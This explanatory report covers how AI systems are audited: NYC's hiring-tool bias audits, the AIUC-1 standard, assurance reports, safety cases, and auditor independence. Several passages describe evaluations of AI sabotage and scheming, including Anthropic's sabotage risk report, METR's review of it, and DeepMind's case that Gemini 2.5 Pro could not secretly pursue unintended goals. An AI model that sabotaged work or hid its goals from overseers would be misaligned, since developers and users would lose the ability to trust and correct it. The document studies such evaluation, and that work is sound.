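The framework appeals to a small company mainly because it is flexible. The company can start with the dosing errors, which could kill someone, and leave less urgent problems for later, whereas ISO certification would require it to build a whole management system first. The disadvantage is that the company alone decides whether it has done enough. Some companies use the framework to organize their work and then seek ISO certification so that an outsider reviews the results.

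### AIUC-1 and other product-level schemes

The AIUC-1 standard requires an outsider to attack the chatbot, unlike a management-system certificate or a self-assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions), launched the standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its product leak data, give harmful answers or take unauthorized actions. The company must repeat the main outside tests at least every three months.

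A pharmacy would therefore learn more about the chatbot's resistance to attack from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It might still learn little about the chatbot's answers on doses, because general tests for false or harmful answers may include few questions about children's medicines or dangerous combinations of drugs. The pharmacy would need to see the test questions to find out. Three months is also long enough for a supplier to change the model and for attackers to share a new method of attack.

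The startup has mixed incentives because it both sets the standard and sells insurance. Claims over product failures cost it money, which is a reason to test strictly, but a standard that few companies can meet brings in few customers.

The engineering association IEEE runs another product-level scheme, CertifAIEd, which assesses individual systems for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. Buyers cannot treat such certificates as interchangeable, because a product could resist every attack in an AIUC-1 test and still favor one group of people over another.

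### What New York City requires

All of these checks are voluntary. The best-documented compulsory check is the bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in late 2021 and began enforcing on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

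Suppose the pharmacy chain uses software to rank applicants for jobs in the city. If the software counts as an "automated employment decision tool", the chain may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The chain must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

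Whether the law covers the software depends partly on how the employer uses it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three uses that are covered: the employer relies on the software's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. If the chain gives the software's score half the weight in its decisions, and experience and an interview a quarter each, the software needs an audit. A rival that uses the same software but gives the interview more weight than the score may not need one. In that case, the rival's applicants face the same possible bias in the software but have no audit to read.

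### Working out the impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Say that 500 women and 500 men apply to the pharmacy chain, and the software advances 140 women and 200 men:

Selection rate for women = 140 ÷ 500 = 28%

Selection rate for men = 200 ÷ 500 = 40%

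Impact ratio for women = 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The chain's software would have had to advance at least 160 women, 20 more than it did, to reach 0.80. The rule is only a rough guide, and a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, at 0.80 or any other level. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. The chain could post its 0.70, change nothing and still comply with the law, although it would also have to obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination.

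The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity and for each combination of race and sex. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit can contain 23 ratios. Some will be based on very few people. In a group of ten applicants, one more selection can raise the rate from 30% to 40%, and the ratio for this employer from 0.75 to 1.00. The city therefore lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the groups they leave out are Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so applicants from these groups often learn nothing from the audit.

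### What the ratio leaves out

A good ratio does not show that the software picks good pharmacists. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1.00 but be useless. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) poses the older civil rights question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. An auditor can complete a Local Law 144 audit without answering that question.

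The ratio also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Software that rejected every applicant over 55, or misread the speech of applicants with a stammer, could still score perfectly. So could software that applicants had learned to fool by hiding keywords in their résumés.

If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit can miss bias even in the categories it covers. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 250 of the 500 women and 250 of the 500 men do, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But suppose the chain has time to interview only the 100 applicants with the highest scores, and 80 of them are men. Then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, for a ratio of 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the law for relying on measures that do not match how employers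 use these tools.

Many applicants also decline to give their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to a single group. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

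Suppose another 100 people applied to the pharmacy chain without giving their sex. If the men's rate stayed at 40%, the results for women could range from alarming to perfect.

| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation, as the law allows | 28% | 0.70 |
| All women, none selected | 140 ÷ 600 = 23.3% | 0.58 |
| All women, all selected | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% | 1.00 |

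These are extreme cases, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. A reader of a single audit has no way to narrow this range.

The city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Most employers lease their software from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditors have access to its training data or inner workings. An auditor may therefore report that the software favors men but be unable to find out why.

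### What employers have posted

In the fall of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

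The study cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the law does not cover. It might also have sent its notices by email, or hidden the audit where the students did not find it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not check this. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

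At least one employer in the survey had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had done the same, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, and the researchers could not establish why.

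Selective publication could produce such a gap. Suppose 50 of 100 employers have a ratio below 0.80. If only five of them post their audits, but all 50 of the other employers do, 91% of the posted audits will show a ratio of at least 0.80. Job seekers who read them will think employers' results are much better than they are. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because a posted ratio can become evidence in a discrimination case.

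Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine in 386, since an audit with 20 good ratios and one bad one counts toward the 53%. All of the low ratios appeared when auditors broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit that only compared men with women would have missed them.

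The audits varied widely in quality. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1.00, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group. Some auditors lacked real hiring data and used test data instead, as the law permits. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they could not reveal any bias in the software. The law also lets employers pool their data, so the pharmacy chain could post an audit that included data on few or none of its own applicants.

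The audits that Gerchick and colleagues compared across two years also often lacked version numbers or other signs of whether the vendor had changed the software. If a ratio improved from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had fixed the software or different people had applied. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which removed the evidence needed to compare them.

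Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed anything. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide before running a test which results would be concerning. Local Law 144 does not require this, so an auditor can choose a standard after seeing the numbers.

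### The Comptroller's review and enforcement since

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints and, as Hoodline (2026) reports, received only two about hiring tools in that time. One reason may be that complaining was difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

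DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted no audit.

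In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for it. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) described an "education-first approach". The city's technology office could have supplied expertise, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

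DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Those refusals matter because rejected applicants usually don't know how an employer weighed the software's score, so they have little basis for a complaint.

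DCWP has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI in a speech in the fall of 2026. A bill introduced in 2026 would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal, and New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees.

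Stricter enforcement could produce more and better audits, but it would not change what Local Law 144 requires of an employer with a bad result. DCWP could fine the pharmacy chain for failing to post its ratio of 0.70, but not for the ratio itself.

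## How are audits documented?

Many of New York's published bias audits were hard to use because they left out basic facts, such as which version of the software the auditor had tested. People who did not take part in an audit can judge it only from its documents. Good documents let them work out what the auditor checked, how, and how far to trust the result.

### What a usable report contains

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, found that most gave little guidance on how to report an AI evaluation, and proposed a template. The table below combines that template with the contents Brundage and colleagues recommend, and applies both to an invented audit of the pharmacy chatbot.

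| What to include | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "The chatbot never recommends a dose above the one on the label" | Nobody can check a claim as vague as "safe" |
| The criteria | Any dose above the printed maximum counts as an error | The auditor could otherwise decide what counts as an error after seeing the answers |
| Version and date | Version 3.2, October 5–16, 2026 | The buyer may have a different version |
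| Access granted and refused | Complaint log and instructions; no training data for the underlying model | The auditor may have found no problem because the company blocked the search |
| Methods | 2,000 new questions, each asked once; two pharmacists scored the answers | Another method could give another result |
| Raw results | Six excessive doses, printed in full | One answer may be far more dangerous than the other five |
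| Uncertainty | True error rate probably between 0.11% and 0.65% | Another 2,000 questions might produce more or fewer errors |
| Limits | English only; no questions about children under two | Readers may assume that the audit covered everything |
| Conflicts of interest | The company paid the fee and buys nothing else from the auditor | Readers can judge the auditor's motives |
| Control over the text | The company could correct facts and request redactions, but not change the conclusion | The company might otherwise have softened the findings |
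| Expiry | April 16, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the underlying model | An old result may not describe the current product |

Raw results matter because an accurate summary can still mislead. In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. As evidence of the model's limits, the company cited a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that five of the 16 had first given more positive answers and changed them after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were public, but in a different document.

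Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item in their template zero to two points. The reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and worst on how the company had chosen and paid them (0.15). Readers therefore learned least about what would help them judge an evaluator's independence. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

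Outsiders' reports were not reliably more complete than developers' own. METR's three reports had average scores between 0.78 and 0.89 across all items, while Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 averaged 1.44 and DeepSeek's paper on R1 averaged 0.22. METR's 2026 reviews contain much more about access and editorial control than those early reports.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and lists of findings

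Accountants have a standard way to tell readers how much work went into a conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets rules for checking almost anything other than past financial results. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard suits AI systems, though BABL AI sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The standard covers how to conduct and report an engagement, but it has no criteria for judging whether a chatbot is safe, so the auditor would have to find those elsewhere.

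For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The conclusion takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the company has stated its error rate correctly in all material respects."

For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The auditor states the conclusion in negative form, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company has misstated its error rate." The report must warn readers that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. If something looks wrong, the auditor must investigate until they can dismiss or confirm the concern.

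The negative form can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose 0.3% of the chatbot's dosing answers are dangerous. An auditor who reads only 50 answers has an 86% chance of finding none that are dangerous (0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86), and could then truthfully write that nothing came to light. The IAASB requires enough work for the assurance to be meaningful but leaves the amount to the auditor's judgment, so readers of a limited-assurance report need to read its summary of the work. They should also check which scale the auditor used, because AAL-1 is also labeled "limited" but refers to a particular kind of frontier audit.

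Some engagements give no assurance in this sense. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports the findings. For the chatbot, the report might be "We asked the 2,000 questions that the company supplied and counted six excessive doses." That can be useful, but the accountant gives no opinion on whether those were the right questions or whether six is too many. Many AI evaluations resemble this, even when companies call them audits in press releases.

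An auditor may also decline to give a clean opinion. Six excessive doses are enough to disprove the claim that the chatbot "never" exceeds the label. If the company's statement also made privacy claims that held up, the auditor might give a *qualified* conclusion, which accepts the statement "except for" the dosing claim. If the auditor thought the errors undermined the whole statement, the conclusion would be *adverse*. If the company refused to hand over its complaint log, the auditor might have too little evidence for any opinion and would have to *disclaim* a conclusion or withdraw. A company that advertises only that it "completed an ISAE 3000 engagement" could have received any of these.

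### The trail behind the report

The audit report is the last of several documents. The first is usually the engagement letter, the contract that sets out the scope, purpose and each side's responsibilities. It should also specify who may edit or block the report, since the company has little reason to give up that power after seeing a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also recommend *pre-registration*, in which the auditor records the questions, measures and pass marks before running any tests.

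Auditors keep logs during testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to record each change they make to a test as they go, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network represents nine countries and the European Union. Suppose a chatbot makes 40 errors on a first run and six after the auditor changes some of the questions. A second auditor could tell from the log whether the first had fixed confusing questions or dropped hard ones. If a program grades the answers, the network also advises evaluators to compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

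The logs become part of the working papers, the auditor's private file. Under ISAE 3000, the file must be clear enough for an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job to understand what the auditor did, what evidence the auditor obtained and how the important judgments were reached. If some evidence contradicts the conclusion, the auditor must record how they dealt with it. Once the file is complete, the auditor may not delete anything from it until the retention period ends. These papers can also matter in a lawsuit.

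ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to ask the company for a signed statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about. A manager who hid a complaint log would have to sign a false statement or refuse to sign, and a refusal would require the auditor to reconsider how far to trust the company's other evidence. The signed statement does not prove anything about the chatbot itself.

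The company then responds to a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's answers where appropriate. METR's sabotage review shows how much readers can learn from this exchange. Anthropic shared its draft report on February 11, 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. METR then published a review of each version and a list of the objections it had dropped because of the revisions, including two significant ones and six minor ones. METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original version because it contains all the objections.

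METR's review also records some answers that Anthropic gave only in private. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

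For each finding, a remediation record lists what the company changed, when, and who checked the change. If the software company corrects the six dosing answers and the auditor asks the same 2,000 questions again, a perfect score might mean only that the company fixed those six answers. The auditor should ask new questions and record both results.

ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to respond appropriately if they learn of something after signing that would have changed the report. But the auditor has no duty to keep looking for such information, so the report needs an expiry date.

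Most readers see only a public summary of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a shorter version with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Without that statement, the company could quote the good findings and leave out the auditor's reservations.

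### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

A small firm auditing its first AI product would have to invent much of this paperwork. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed four ready-made documents for such audits.

- A *responsibility matrix* matches six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects) with each stage of a project, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch.
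- An *interview protocol* lists questions for each group about the stages in which it was involved.
- A *maturity matrix* describes four levels of practice for each topic: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor scores the process and the outcome separately.
- A *report template* turns those scores into an overall grade and recommendations.

The lowest of the four overall grades is for inadequate access, much like an accountant's disclaimer. The other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them without showing best practice, or meet best practice. The recommendations come from the next level up in the maturity matrix, so a company with a "basic" score can see what "intermediate" would require. At the next assessment, the assessor checks whether the company followed the recommendations and, if not, what stopped it.

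Two members of the team tried the method on the document-tagging tool and the housing tool. They interviewed four people about the first, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven about the second, which was still in testing. They learned that managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The designers had not consulted its intended users enough, and one interviewee said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. A test of either model's accuracy would probably have missed these problems.

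The trials tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, so they had little evidence for the half of the maturity matrix that concerns outcomes. They also had no comparison group using another method. The six outside experts judged the framework mainly from a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive, but one called it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third could not imagine any organization they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance services, and NIST each provided part of the funding.

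### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Frontier developers also publish documents of their own. A system card covers a single model, whereas a risk report may cover all the models a company used over several months and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Either can leave out details that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, gives the example of a developer claiming that a model scores "above human average" without saying which humans it means. Those humans could be first-year students or professional virologists.

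A developer's own report can still contain damaging admissions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's 186-page report raised its ratings for two of four kinds of risk, though neither went above "low". One increase followed the disclosure that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. Readers of a self-published report cannot test that assumption, but an auditor with access to the company's incident log could at least check for omissions.

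A *safety case* can connect these documents in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For the chatbot, the main claim might be that pharmacies can let it answer dosing questions without adding to the number of overdoses. Two smaller claims could support it: that the chatbot rarely recommends more than the label's maximum dose, and that a filter catches most of its errors. The chatbot's answers to the 2,000 questions are evidence for the first claim, and tests of the filter are evidence for the second. The safety case must also include reasons to believe that the two claims together are enough. For example, a filter that recognizes only brand names may miss the chatbot's errors about generic drugs.

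A frontier developer could take evidence for its safety case from a system card and present the argument in a risk report. An auditor could then check that argument step by step.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI developers have adopted the term but not enough of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI developers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. As Feakins and colleagues point out, nobody considers an aircraft safe just because it did not crash during testing. They warn that a safety case written late to justify a decision can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving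 whatever the company has already built.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports several such weaknesses in a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that this model did not have both. For the outside review, six people examined the argument for about one day a week over three months.

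The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The company had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so they chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also did not specify what would make it expire, even though DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities the model supposedly lacked.

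Barrett and colleagues also argued that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change to an important system.

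The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the necessary stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about its situational awareness. They did not show that the model was dangerous, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They had little contact with the company, which might have been able to answer some of their objections.

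### How to explain a redaction

According to UK AISI's summary of its advice, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends disclosing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding hazardous data and successful attack techniques. If a paragraph is blacked out without explanation, readers can't tell whether it contained a trade secret or the worst finding in the report.

METR used four questions to judge the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. What kind of material did the company remove, and how much? Is the stated reason accurate? Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? Is the missing text relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report? METR could publish its answers without revealing the text. It noted, for example, that the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

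METR disclosed that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, could veto its publication. METR reported that it had reworded one minor point at Anthropic's request and that none of its main conclusions depended on the omitted details. It wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

A shorter explanation of what was left out can work for a shorter report. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had cut from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says in one sentence near the top that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR could not have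 written that about its later study of Anthropic's research speed, which was heavily redacted.

For the chatbot, the auditor might write: "We have removed the wording of the 600 prompts we used to seek other customers' prescriptions, because attackers could reuse them. This was our decision, not the company's. The prompts cover six methods of attack, which we list below, and our conclusion about privacy depends on them." A reader learns what is missing, who removed it and why it matters, and an attacker gets very little. Barrett and colleagues add that a developer should, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see such evidence under controlled conditions.

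### Rewording "independently audited and safe"

Suppose the software company now wants to put "independently audited and safe" on its website. In the hypothetical audit, the auditors found six excessive doses in 2,000 answers and failed in all 600 attempts to obtain another customer's prescriptions.

A company that says it was "independently audited" leaves out the fact that it paid for the audit. It can fix this by naming the auditor and disclosing the fee arrangement. "Audited" could mean anything from a limited look at the company's policies to a full opinion on its product, so the company should also link to the report and state what the auditor examined.

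The word "safe" is the hardest to defend. The observed error rate was 0.3%, but with only six errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.65%. At those rates, if customers ask 100,000 similar questions a month, the chatbot would give an excessive dose in 110 to 650 of its answers. That range assumes that the auditor's questions resemble the customers'. The privacy result is narrower still, because it covers only six methods of attack and a thief might try others.

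The evidence would support something like this:

> In October 2026, Example Auditors tested version 3.2 of our chatbot with 2,000 dosing questions in English. Six answers (0.3%) recommended more than the maximum dose on the label. The auditors also made 600 attempts to obtain another customer's prescriptions, using six methods, and none succeeded. The audit did not cover questions about children under two or later versions of the chatbot. We paid for the audit but could not change its conclusions. The full report includes all six errors.

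The company's marketing department would probably want a stronger claim. To make one, the company has to improve the chatbot and pay for another test. If version 3.3 then answers 2,000 new questions without recommending an excessive dose, the company can report that result, and the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level. The company still could not claim that the chatbot never recommends an excessive dose, because the test does not rule out a lower error rate.

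## Can an auditor paid by the company be trusted?

An auditor paid by the company can sometimes be trusted, but the fee is a reason to be lenient, and auditors in other industries have often been lenient because of it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Brundage and colleagues found little other evidence on how well alternatives to client payment work.

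### How a client can influence its auditor

A company that makes a pharmacy chatbot can hire a different auditor next year if this year's report is harsh, and both sides know this. Even if the company never asks for a favorable report, the auditor might accept a borderline dose recommended by the chatbot as harmless, perhaps without noticing its own bias.

A company can also try several auditors and publish only the best result, a form of *auditor shopping*. In the earlier example, the strict audit passed 20% of unsafe products, and a buyer could be 95% confident that a product that passed was safe. If every company can try three such auditors and publish any pass, and the auditors make mistakes independently, an unsafe product has a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³). The buyer's confidence then falls to 89%, although each auditor is as strict as before.

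The pressure grows if the auditor sells the client other services. A firm that earns $50,000 from auditing the chatbot and $500,000 from advising its maker has far more to lose than the audit fee.

An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the company for access. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it large amounts of free model time, and it cannot study their unreleased models or internal records without their permission. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their criticism to keep such access. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes the whole method, so a developer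 can also influence a study before it begins.

Some developers also control what assessors publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts for testing models before release. Assessors must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and must keep secret their own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its approval to those grounds. One excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on versions that OpenAI has released to the public, but customers may already be using the model by then. METR got better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to backlist, the companies approved the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial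 control.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule necessary but insufficient, since an assessor may still hope for another contract.

Assessors disagree about what money they should accept. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in established industries do. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes frontier audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR's rules would forbid. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders. That company runs the AIUC-1 standard and could gain if more AI companies bought audits.

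### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who measured pollution on three visits a year and sent their reports to the state regulator.

The court foresaw conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate renewed every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. The system still worked badly. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

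Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities for two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
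- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These *back-checks* came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

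To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges make secret back-checks at some of the plants where those rules applied. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, while only 19% of the back-checks were.

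Under the new system, the rate of false compliance reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

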